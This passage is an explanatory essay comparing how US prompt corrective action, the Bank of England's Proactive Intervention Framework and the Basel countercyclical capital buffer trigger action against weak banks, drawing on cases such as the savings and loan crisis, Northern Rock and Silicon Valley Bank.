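American bank regulators once had nearly as much freedom to decide when to act against a failing bank as WHO's director-general has in declaring an emergency. Congress took much of that freedom away in 1991 because regulators had too often delayed action.

Regulators' costliest delay came during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Many became insolvent (their assets were worth less than their debts). The government insured the deposits, but its thrift insurance fund could not afford to close every insolvent thrift and repay the customers. Regulators instead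 practiced what economists call *forbearance*. They lowered capital requirements and allowed accounting methods that hid losses, hoping that thrifts would recover when rates fell.

Forbearance made the losses larger. The owners of an insolvent thrift have nothing left to lose, so they are drawn to risky loans. They keep the profit if the loans succeed, and the insurance fund pays if the loans fail. Politicians also pressed regulators to hold off. In 1987 five senators met with regulators about the investigation of Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for them. Examiners recommended seizing Lincoln that year, but the government waited until 1989, and the failure cost it about $3 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) counts 1,020 thrift failures between 1980 and 1990, at a cost of about $100 billion.

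Supervisors of ordinary banks were hesitant too. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the problems that had depleted it. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO told Congress that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would force them to act.

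Congress enacted such a system later that year and called it *prompt corrective action* (PCA). The law requires increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below each of a series of fixed ratios. The aim, according to the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section, is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when a bank fails.

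### Capital and the five categories

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts, which include its deposits. A bank with assets of $100 and debts of $92 has capital of $8, so it can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns.

Regulators compare capital with assets in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. Risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight, so a typical business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts as zero. The three risk-based ratios each use a different definition of capital. Common equity Tier 1 is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Tier 1 adds certain preferred shares, and total capital also adds some long-term debt and reserves for bad loans.

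| Category | Common equity Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Total capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 6.5% or more | 8% or more | 10% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 4.5% or more | 6% or more | 8% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | Below 6% | Below 8% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 4% | Below 6% | Below 3% |

The fifth category, critically undercapitalized, has a separate test, which a bank meets when its tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less. Tangible equity is roughly Tier 1 capital minus assets, such as goodwill, that a failed bank could not sell. A bank's worst ratio determines its category, just as the worst reading determines the emergency class at a nuclear plant.

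| Category | What must happen | What regulators may add |
|---|---|---|
| Adequately capitalized | The bank stops taking deposits through brokers unless it gets a waiver | Restrictions under their ordinary powers |
| Undercapitalized | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, limits its growth and seeks approval for acquisitions and new branches | Sanctions from the next level |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Regulators impose at least one sanction from a list, such as a forced share sale or merger, a cap on deposit interest rates or the dismissal of directors. Senior executives need approval for bonuses and raises | More sanctions from the list |
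| Critically undercapitalized | Regulators put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agree that another course would serve the law's aim better | Tighter limits on the bank's business in the meantime |

The FDIC runs the insurance fund and normally acts as receiver, which means it takes over the failed bank, sells what it can and pays insured depositors. Regulators who choose another course must justify it again every 90 days. After roughly a year, the law requires a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are solvent and recovering.

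A bank's category follows from figures it reports every quarter, so nobody has to declare it. Regulators can treat a bank as one category weaker if they find it unsafe, but they cannot use this power to classify it as critically undercapitalized. They have no similar power to treat it as stronger. The emergency director at a nuclear plant has similar one-way discretion.

### Working down the ladder

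Suppose a bank has $200 million in cash and government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero, and $800 million in business loans, which have a risk weight of 100 percent. It owes depositors $910 million. Its $90 million of capital is all common equity, so its three risk-based ratios are the same. Borrowers then begin to default.

| Total loan losses | Capital left | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Category |
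|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 million | 11.3% | 9.0% | Well capitalized |
| $15 million | $75 million | 9.6% | 7.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| $30 million | $60 million | 7.8% | 6.2% | Undercapitalized |
| $50 million | $40 million | 5.3% | 4.2% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| $75 million | $15 million | 2.1% | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalized |

The total capital ratio triggers the first three drops, and the tangible equity test triggers the last. When regulators close the bank, its books still show $15 million more in assets than in debts. If the books are accurate, the FDIC can sell the assets, repay every depositor and lose nothing. PCA's protection of the insurance fund therefore depends on the books being accurate to within 2% of the bank's assets.

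### The first fifteen years

PCA seems to have encouraged banks to hold more capital. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques's *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law passed without taking offsetting risks. FDIC officials later told GAO that banks often stay well above the thresholds to avoid mandatory sanctions. But the economy was also recovering and international capital rules were taking effect, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from PCA.

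Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. That record is weak evidence of how the triggers would perform in a crisis.

### The crisis of 2007 to 2010

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reviewed the crisis period and reported that 569 banks fell into one of the three undercapitalized categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

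| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for 25 other banks that failed without entering PCA. After accounting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that PCA had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The insurance fund fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit of almost $21 billion at the end of 2009.

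A median loss of 27.7% shows how much a bank's books could overstate the value of its assets. If the hypothetical bank above had cost the fund that much, its remaining assets, recorded at $925 million, would have brought in only about $654 million after costs. A 2% cushion is far too small to cover a gap of that size.

Only 30 of the 569 banks, about one in 20, were open and out of trouble at the end. PCA may have helped some of them recover, but even if all 30 were false alarms, the rate is very low. Under the cost-loss rule, so few false alarms would make sense only if intervening cost nearly as much as a failure. The undercapitalized category requires little more than a plan and limits on growth, so banks probably had to be much too weak before they entered it.

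The levels also gave less gradual warning than the law was designed to provide. Of the 270 banks, 108 skipped the undercapitalized category and entered PCA at one of the two lower levels. Nearly half failed after being undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

### Why capital falls late

Capital falls only when a bank records a loss. A borrower may miss payments for months before the bank writes down the loan, and managers have some discretion over the size and timing of the write-down. By the time capital falls, the bank's earnings, loans and management may have been deteriorating for a year or more. Capital is therefore a *lagging indicator*, one that changes after the condition it is supposed to reveal.

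GAO tested other indicators that researchers had identified in the 1990s. In early 2007, bad loans equalled 1.3% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.6% at healthy ones. By early 2008, before most of the failures, the figures had risen to 4.5% and 1.3%. A model that combined several indicators put the chance of failure within a year at about 20% for banks that failed without entering PCA, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

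Supervisors had noticed the problems too. Of 252 failed banks, more than four in five had been on an internal watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Many supervisors did little in response. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to 22% among later failures.

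A joint evaluation by the bank regulators' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had implemented PCA appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the sudden downturn had limited its effect. Regulators could therefore follow the rule correctly and still act too late. The 1991 law also required them to set standards for management, earnings and asset quality, but it made action on those standards largely optional, and regulators rarely used those provisions.

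PCA still had practical benefits. State regulators told to keep a failing bank open could point to the law. The 90-day limit gave potential buyers time to inspect the bank's assets, which, according to FDIC officials, led to higher bids. These benefits help explain why 23 of the 29 experts GAO surveyed wanted to modify PCA and hardly any wanted to abolish it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, was well capitalized when it failed on March 10, 2023. Its parent company had a common equity Tier 1 ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 10% for similar large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

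SVB's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which carried almost no risk of default but paid low fixed rates. When market rates rise, these bonds lose value because buyers can get a better return elsewhere. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $76 for every $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4.5%.

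These losses are *unrealized* until the bank sells. SVB classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity", which let it keep them on its books at roughly what it had paid. The rest were "available for sale", and the rules for a bank of its size let it leave those losses out of regulatory capital as well. This accounting is reasonable for a bank that can hold its bonds until they mature, since the government will repay them in full. But if too many depositors withdraw their money, the bank has to sell early and take the losses.

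By the end of 2022, SVB's unrealized losses on held-to-maturity bonds were more than $15 billion, or 89% of its common equity Tier 1 capital. Subtracting them from that capital would have left about $2 billion, roughly 1% of its assets and below the 2% line for a critically undercapitalized bank. *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) notes that SVB would still have counted as well capitalized if only the losses on its available-for-sale bonds had been subtracted.

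SVB's other weakness was that about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 limit, so depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, a large bank that failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

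A quarterly capital ratio and a 90-day deadline were too slow to stop a two-day run. If the ratio had included the bond losses, which had built up over a year, the rules might have prompted action on them.

### Supervisors who saw problems and waited

PCA left the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, free to act earlier on its own authority. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, published seven weeks after the failure, reports that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months working on an informal agreement requiring it to fix its management, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

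SVB had also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, starting in July 2022. According to the review, these failures breached a regulation, and supervisors should have demanded immediate action. Instead, they accepted the bank's view that the shortfall was "operational", while its managers switched to easier assumptions for the test.

The review blames a culture of consensus in which staff kept gathering evidence as the bank deteriorated. Staff also described pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a new supervisory team found serious weaknesses in late 2021 but was reluctant to downgrade a bank that colleagues had rated satisfactory seven months earlier. SVB's strong profits also reassured the team, although they came partly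 from the bonds that later brought the bank down.

The Federal Reserve was judging itself here, and its new leadership had an interest in blaming policies adopted under the old. But the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found similar delays. It reports that a surveillance team had identified SVB in 2022 as having some of the largest unrealized losses on held-to-maturity bonds. Examiners scheduled a review of the bank's interest-rate risk for May 2023, but the bank failed in March.

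Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead describes SVB's supervisors as quite assertive, but about compliance, governance and immaterial risks rather than those that caused the bank to fail. The inspector general partly agreed, finding that examiners had concentrated on how SVB managed risk and paid too little attention to its financial condition. When examiners issue many findings, the few that matter can be overlooked, especially if none carries a prescribed response.

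### What a better trigger might measure

The experts GAO surveyed in 2011 favoured adjusting the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, raising them for all banks, or adding a trigger based on something other than capital. Bad loans were a popular choice for the extra trigger. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) proposes a ratio that accounts for bad loans and that depositors could check themselves.

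These proposals suited the crisis that had just happened. A bad-loan trigger would have missed SVB, whose trouble came from bonds that were never going to default. GAO's 2011 model treated large holdings of securities as a sign of safety, because a bank can normally sell them to repay depositors. Securities made up 55% of the assets of SVB's parent, more than twice the average for similar banks, so it would have looked unusually safe on that measure.

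Unrealized losses would have been a better signal, but a noisy one. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 10% of American banks, or several hundred, had larger unrealized losses than SVB, while only 1% had a higher share of uninsured deposits. A sensible design might therefore require a light measure, such as an immediate review, based on bond losses alone, and restrict the bank only when its depositors are also likely to withdraw their money.

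In 2023 regulators proposed that banks with more than $100 billion in assets count losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, but not losses on held-to-maturity bonds. Banks had already moved about $900 billion of securities into the held-to-maturity class during 2022, which obscured $175 billion of losses. A rule that counted losses only on available-for-sale bonds would give banks another reason to classify bonds as held-to-maturity.

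A liquidity trigger would depend on whether a bank has enough cash and easily sold assets to meet withdrawals. Under the rules in force before the Federal Reserve relaxed them in 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required amount in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. That would have given supervisors a formal reason to act months before the run. However, news of a breach may start a run, but keeping the breach secret prevents outsiders from checking whether supervisors acted.

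Others would rely on investors. Plosser (2010), in *Prompt Corrective Action*, argued that discretionary supervision could not by itself prevent excessive risk-taking, and that reform should strengthen market discipline. A trigger could, for example, use a bank's share price. But in SVB's case, the market's warning was not much clearer than the supervisors'. SVB's share price fell during 2022 and more investors bet against it, but on March 1, 2023, only one of the 24 analysts covering the company recommended selling, and the rating agencies had not downgraded it.

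### Rules or discretion

The best argument for automatic triggers is that supervisors have hesitated when left to their own judgment. In the 1980s, before the 2008 failures, and at Silicon Valley Bank, they identified problems early but were slow to act. With fixed triggers, banks also know in advance what will happen. Britain relies more on supervisors' judgment, which works only if supervisors are willing to act.

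Critics of automatic triggers point out that sanctions may frighten off the investors a weak bank needs, since closure would wipe them out. In a general downturn, triggers also push many banks to cut lending at once, a problem that the Basel countercyclical capital buffer is meant to ease. Banks also manage the figures that regulators measure. These problems are good reasons to keep the first required steps mild, but weaker reasons to let supervisors do nothing, because a modest early response does little harm to a healthy bank.

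In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider noncapital triggers. Regulators considered them but added none. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) called for more timely escalation, and GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers by law. It also asked the Federal Reserve to set measurable criteria for when a supervisory concern should become an enforcement action. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026. GAO still listed its request to the Federal Reserve as open after an update that August.

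Other changes have loosened requirements. In November 2025 regulators relaxed a leverage standard for the largest banking groups, whose insured banks had needed a ratio of 6% to count as well capitalized. They also proposed letting small banks under a simplified regime count as well capitalized with a leverage ratio of 8%, down from 9%. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had proposed limiting formal supervisory findings mainly to material financial risks. That proposal addresses the complaint in the House testimony, and it could help examiners notice another bank with problems like SVB's if they recognize which risks are material.

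In November 2025, the Federal Reserve also changed how it rates large banking groups. A group with one "deficient" rating can now still count as "well managed", which makes it easier to expand, as long as the rating is not the most severe kind. SVB's parent had exactly one such rating, for governance and controls, when it failed.

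## The Bank of England's Proactive Intervention Framework

Britain also learned from bank failures that its supervisors had acted too late. The US Congress had responded to that lesson in 1991 by taking discretion away from supervisors, whereas Britain asked its supervisors to use more judgment and to act sooner. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, does this through its Proactive Intervention Framework, which places every firm at one of five stages according to how close the PRA thinks it is to failing. No fixed ratio determines a firm's stage, and the PRA does not normally disclose the stage to the firm or to anyone else outside the authorities.

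### What went wrong before 2008

In September 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century. The bank relied on borrowing from financial markets, and that funding had dried up the month before. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2008 that the bank's rapid growth and falling share price were clear warnings. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the supervisor at the time, had increased its contact with the bank but had not addressed the weakness in its funding. A capital trigger would probably not have helped, because in June 2007 the FSA had approved a new way of measuring risk that lowered Northern Rock's capital requirement, and in July the bank announced a higher dividend.

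HBOS, a much larger bank than Northern Rock, failed in 2008. The official review, published in 2015, found that the FSA had not appreciated the full extent of the bank's risks and so could not intervene in time. FSA supervisors had not examined HBOS closely enough, whereas at Northern Rock they had seen signs of trouble but done too little about them.

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), Andrew Bailey, its first chief executive, recalled that the consensus before the financial crisis had favoured weaker standards and less active supervision. He thought that every major British failure of capital or liquidity had begun with bad governance and management. If he was right, falling capital is a late sign of trouble, and supervisors may find the cause by studying how a bank is run. Critics of this approach argued that supervisors could never understand the risks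 of complex banks and should rely on simple measures instead. Bailey welcomed simple measures, such as the leverage ratio, as a second view of a bank, but did not think they could replace judgment.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took over from the Financial Services Authority as supervisor of banks in April 2013. In the PRA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2014* (2014), Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, promised that supervisors would not wait for a firm to break a specific rule before acting.

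### The five stages

Readers need three terms to follow the stages. A *recovery plan* is a firm's own list of steps it could take to survive a crisis, such as selling part of its business. *Resolution* is the process in which the Bank of England takes charge of a failing bank, for example to sell it or to make its creditors bear losses. The *threshold conditions* are the minimum requirements for staying in business. The table summarizes the Prudential Regulation Authority's approach document (2023).

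| Stage | What supervisors may do to help the firm recover | How the authorities prepare for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low risk to viability | Supervise as normal | Plan for recovery and resolution as normal |
| 2. Moderate risk: weak finances, risk management or governance | Demand more data, use investigatory powers, and set a period for fixing the problems | The Bank may step up its planning, and the deposit insurer may check the firm's customer records |
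| 3. Risk to viability unless the firm acts | Change managers or directors, limit dividends and bonuses, restrict business or growth, and raise capital or liquidity requirements | The Bank steps up its planning if it has not already done so |
| 4. Imminent risk: the firm may soon breach the threshold conditions, but could still be saved | Set a timetable for larger steps, such as selling assets or the whole firm | The Bank and the deposit insurer confirm that everything is ready |
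| 5. In resolution or being wound up | None | The Bank carries out the resolution or oversees the winding-up, and the deposit insurer may pay depositors or fund a transfer of their accounts |

The right-hand column may be the most useful part of the design. The deposit insurer, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, can repay people quickly only if the bank's records show how much each customer is owed in total. Checking those records at stage 2 takes little effort and avoids discovering at stage 5 that they are unusable, which could leave people without money for weeks. Similarly, an Alert at an American nuclear plant gets response centres staffed before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

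The framework prescribes few responses. At stage 2 the PRA commits to making the firm address its deficiencies, but the harsher measures at stage 3 are all optional. US regulators, by contrast, must impose at least one sanction from a broadly similar list on a significantly undercapitalized bank. The British wording has become a little firmer. Under the original design, which the Bank of England and the FSA published in 2012, supervisors were to "review" their actions when a firm moved to a higher stage. Under the 2023 text, they "consider and deploy" an appropriate set of actions. Supervisors are therefore expected to act early, but they still choose which actions to take and have no deadline.

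### How the PRA places a firm

Supervisors assess seven factors: the firm's economic and market environment, business model, management and governance, risk controls, capital, liquidity and operational resilience, meaning its ability to keep working through disruptions such as a computer failure. Operational resilience was not on the list in 2012. The PRA does not publish weights for these factors or scores that separate one stage from the next.

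The stage deliberately leaves out how much damage a firm's failure would do, so a small building society and a global bank that are equally likely to fail belong at the same stage. The PRA measures potential damage on a separate scale of four impact categories, and it does tell firms their category. In the cost-loss rule, the stage is a rough estimate of p and the impact category is a guide to B. Both affect how closely the PRA supervises a firm. Governments that relied on WHO's influenza phases in 2009 had no agreed second scale of this kind.

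Much of the evidence comes from meetings, internal documents and inspections. Supervisors can also order a report on a firm at any stage from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The PRA used this power 33 times in its first 11 months, and the reports cost the firms £11.4 million in total. Almost half of them were about governance, controls and risk management, which no capital ratio measures directly.

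Small firms get much less of this attention. In 2014 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervised about 1,700 firms and dealt with some 1,200 of them in groups of similar firms. According to its annual report (2015), supervisors generally examined such firms individually only when something prompted them to, such as a worrying figure in a regulatory return. Supervisors' judgment of most firms therefore often started with a number.

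Bholat and Brookes (2018), who worked at the Bank, describe how supervisors and a panel decide a firm's stage at a Periodic Summary Meeting, an internal review of the firm's main risks. Senior staff take part. Risk specialists and advisers who don't supervise the firm day to day challenge the assessment. The most important decisions about the largest firms go to the Prudential Regulation Committee, which the governor chairs. The chancellor of the exchequer appoints at least six of the committee's members.

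Challenge from an outside panel might have led supervisors to downgrade Silicon Valley Bank in California earlier. But a panel is also one more group that supervisors have to persuade. Whether it speeds up or delays a move to a higher stage depends largely on whether its members more often ask why a firm's stage is so low or why supervisors want to raise it.

The 2012 design called for a review of each firm's stage at least once a year, and whenever something important changed. The 2023 text says only that the PRA updates its judgment regularly. In January 2026 the PRA announced that it was moving the periodic meetings to a two-year cycle, as it had already begun to do for smaller firms, according to FIN's *PRA publishes 2026 supervisory plans* (2026). The Bank of England added that supervisors would discuss the timing of the next meeting with each firm. A bank can fail in less time than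 that, as Silicon Valley Bank did within a year of the first US interest-rate rise of 2022. Supervisors can still change a firm's stage between meetings, but they now have fewer scheduled occasions when they must review it.

### Why the stages are secret

The PRA says it keeps banks' stages confidential partly because disclosure could set off a run. If it announced that a bank had moved from stage 2 to stage 3, depositors would learn that the supervisor thought the bank might fail unless it changed course. Uninsured depositors might withdraw their money at once, which could push the bank to stage 4 even if the original problem was fixable. The PRA also wants investors and other banks to judge a firm's viability for themselves.

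Secrecy also makes it easier for supervisors to act early. If they knew that a public downgrade might start a run, they would wait until they were almost certain, as WHO officials did when they feared that declaring an emergency over Ebola would bring border closures. A confidential move to stage 2 that proves unnecessary gives the bank some extra work and does the supervisor little harm. C is therefore low, and the cost-loss rule supports acting on weaker evidence.

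Keeping the stage from the bank itself is harder to justify. According to the 2012 document, the PRA would have preferred to tell firms their stage as a summary of its overall view, but European disclosure law might have obliged some of them to publish it. The 2023 text keeps the practice even though Britain has since left the European Union. After each periodic meeting, the PRA does send most firms a letter setting out its greatest concerns, and it expects a named senior manager to take responsibility for each one. But a board that receives the concerns without the stage may underestimate how worried its supervisor is.

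Because the PRA keeps a firm's stage secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it raises the stage in time. If a firm stays at stage 2, they cannot know whether its supervisor was afraid to raise it or correctly concluded that nothing was wrong. The law requires the PRA to investigate possible regulatory failures and report on them to the Treasury. However, the PRA itself decides whether such a failure may have occurred, and its policy is that a firm's collapse does not automatically indicate one.

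Much of this secrecy could be temporary, because disclosing a bank's stage can't cause a run once the bank has failed. The Federal Reserve published its confidential ratings of Silicon Valley Bank within two months of the failure, which showed that supervisors had been slow to downgrade it. If the PRA routinely published the stages of failed firms, outsiders could check its timing at little risk to anyone, although they would still not see the false alarms.

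### What the public evidence can show

The 2012 design included a plan to publish the number of firms at each stage, and by 2014 the PRA was putting yearly totals on its website. Readers can tell from these totals whether supervisors use the middle stages or leave nearly every firm at stage 1, but not whether a particular bank spent two years at stage 3 before it failed or was still at stage 1 the week before. GAO could trace what happened to weak American banks because their categories followed from reported figures, but nobody outside the Bank can do this for the British stages.

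Researchers inside the Bank have had better access. In *Sending firm messages*, Bholat, Brookes and colleagues (2017) analysed the confidential letters that supervisors send to banks and building societies after the periodic meetings. They used a machine-learning method to find the features of language that best distinguished different kinds of letter. According to Bholat and Brookes's summary of the results in *Open letters*, supervisors had become more directive and forward-looking since the financial crisis, and the banks closest to failure received letters with more language about risk. Supervisors write differently to firms they consider weak, which suggests that the stages are more than administrative labels. The letters alone cannot show whether supervisors also act earlier.

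Official reviews have mostly covered other subjects. Bailey reported that the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, had praised the skills of PRA staff in March 2014. Staff skills matter in a system built on judgment, but the PRA was then less than a year old and struggling with slow recruitment and high staff turnover. In March 2016, the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Office published a review of how the PRA promoted competition.

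The best-known recent failure was Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary. On the evening of Friday, March 10, 2023, hours after the American parent failed, the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. It then used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 before business resumed on Monday. Customers kept access to all their deposits, about £6.7 billion, including the large share that insurance did not cover. HSBC expected the subsidiary to have tangible equity of about £1.4 billion, so a capital trigger would have given no warning.

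The Bank could do this because Silicon Valley Bank had turned its British branch into a separate subsidiary in August 2022, under a PRA policy for foreign banks whose branches take substantial deposits from individuals and small companies. One reason to prefer a subsidiary is that British resolution powers can apply to it. The change proved useful seven months later, but it followed from a general policy, not from a judgment that the bank was in danger. The sale is good evidence that the authorities could manage stage 5 over a weekend, but we can't judge how well stages 2 to 4 worked without the firm's history of stages.

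### Judgment compared with fixed triggers

Supervisory judgment should work faster than fixed triggers, because British supervisors can raise a firm's stage on any day and for any reason, whereas the American categories depend on capital, a lagging indicator. The stages are secret, however, so this advantage can't be measured in practice. Fixed triggers are better at ensuring that failing banks are closed. American regulators face a deadline for closing the weakest banks, but a British firm could stay at stage 3 for years while its supervisors kept asking for new plans.

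Fixed triggers clearly withstand pressure better than supervisory judgement does. A bank can argue with a supervisor about whether its board is weak, but it can argue much less about a ratio it has reported itself. The PRA warns firms not to treat their dealings with it as a negotiation, which suggests that some do. According to a paper on early intervention published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors need the will to act as well as the ability, because early decisions are often unpopular and usually rest on incomplete information. The panels, the outside committee members and the confidentiality of the stages all help, but none of them forces supervisors to act.

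The strongest argument for the British approach is that it can use soft information, such as a chief executive who ignores the risk department or a business that is growing faster than its controls. At Northern Rock, such evidence was available well before the capital ratio became informative. American supervisors can also use soft information, through ratings and findings that operate alongside the capital rules, but the British framework links such concerns to a set of possible actions and to preparations for the firm's failure. The strength of that link depends on supervisors' willingness to change a firm's stage.

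A country could use both. A capital ratio could set a firm's minimum stage, and supervisors could still place the firm higher, the same one-way discretion that the emergency director has at a nuclear plant. That would stop supervisors from leaving a visibly undercapitalized bank at stage 2. It would not have helped with Northern Rock, which appeared well enough capitalized to be raising its dividend seven weeks before the run.

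## The Basel countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer responds to lending across a whole country, unlike the British stages and the American capital triggers, which apply to one bank at a time. Regulators make every bank hold extra capital while credit is booming, then drop the requirement when losses come so that banks can keep lending. Officials set the rate by guided discretion, which means they start from a published formula and then use their judgment.

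The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, created the buffer in 2010. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, trace it to March 2009, when the G20 governments called for banks to build up resources in good times to use in bad ones.

Ordinary capital requirements can make a recession worse. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and must keep its capital ratio at 11.5%, including a 2% countercyclical buffer. It then loses $1 billion, and its ratio falls to about 11%. The rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses until it gets back to 11.5%, which it can do by lending about $4 billion less. If many banks do this at once, sound companies lose credit, more borrowers default and the banks lose more. If the regulator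 releases the buffer instead, the requirement drops to 9.5% and the bank can go on lending.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives maintaining this flow of credit as the buffer's main aim. A higher requirement may also restrain a boom by making loans more expensive, but the committee treats that as a side benefit.

### The formula

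The reference rate, or guide, starts from the ratio of credit to GDP. Credit here means all debt of households and non-financial companies, including bonds and loans from non-bank lenders, because banks can suffer from a boom even when other lenders supplied much of the credit. The *credit-to-GDP gap* is this ratio minus its long-term trend, in percentage points.

The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If y is the ratio in each quarter and g is the trend, the filter picks the values of g that make this total as small as possible:

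Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists commonly use 1,600 for business cycles, but the committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer. The filter is also *one-sided*, so the trend for each quarter uses only the data up to that quarter.

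The guide then turns the gap into a buffer rate, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- If the gap is below 2, the rate is 0%.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the rate is (gap − 2)/8 × 2.5%.
- If the gap is above 10, the rate is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 4/8 × 2.5%, or 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion would need an extra $1.25 billion of capital.

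The committee published the British figures for the years around the financial crisis. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Guide rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
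| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide would have indicated a buffer three years before the run on Northern Rock in September 2007, and the maximum buffer one year before. But it would still have indicated the maximum in early 2009, when regulators should have been releasing the buffer. The credit-to-GDP gap kept growing during the crisis, partly because GDP was shrinking.

### What officials may decide for themselves

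The committee knew about this weakness and did not want regulators to apply the formula mechanically. Under its guidance, each country's authority calculates the guide and publishes it regularly. The authority then considers other signs of risk, such as property prices, banks' funding costs and surveys of credit conditions, and sets a rate that may be higher or lower than the guide. It need not give the guide the most weight, but it must take the guide into account and explain what information it used and how.

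The committee expects authorities to review the rate at least every quarter. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the capital, but cuts take effect at once. An authority that releases the buffer quickly should say how long it expects the release to last. Otherwise banks may hold on to the freed capital for fear that the requirement will soon return.

Each rate covers lending in one country, including lending by foreign banks. A bank with 60% of its loans in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% in a country with a 0.5% buffer needs a 1.4% buffer overall. Foreign regulators must apply the host country's rate to their own banks, up to 2.5%, so a country can raise its buffer without losing business to foreign lenders.

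Guided discretion gives outsiders a benchmark to compare a decision with, which the Bank of England's secret stages do not. It also influences who has to justify their position. Officials who choose zero when the guide gives 2% must explain why, but when the guide gives zero, those who want a buffer must make the case for it, and those who are content to wait can point to the guide.

### Why the committee chose credit

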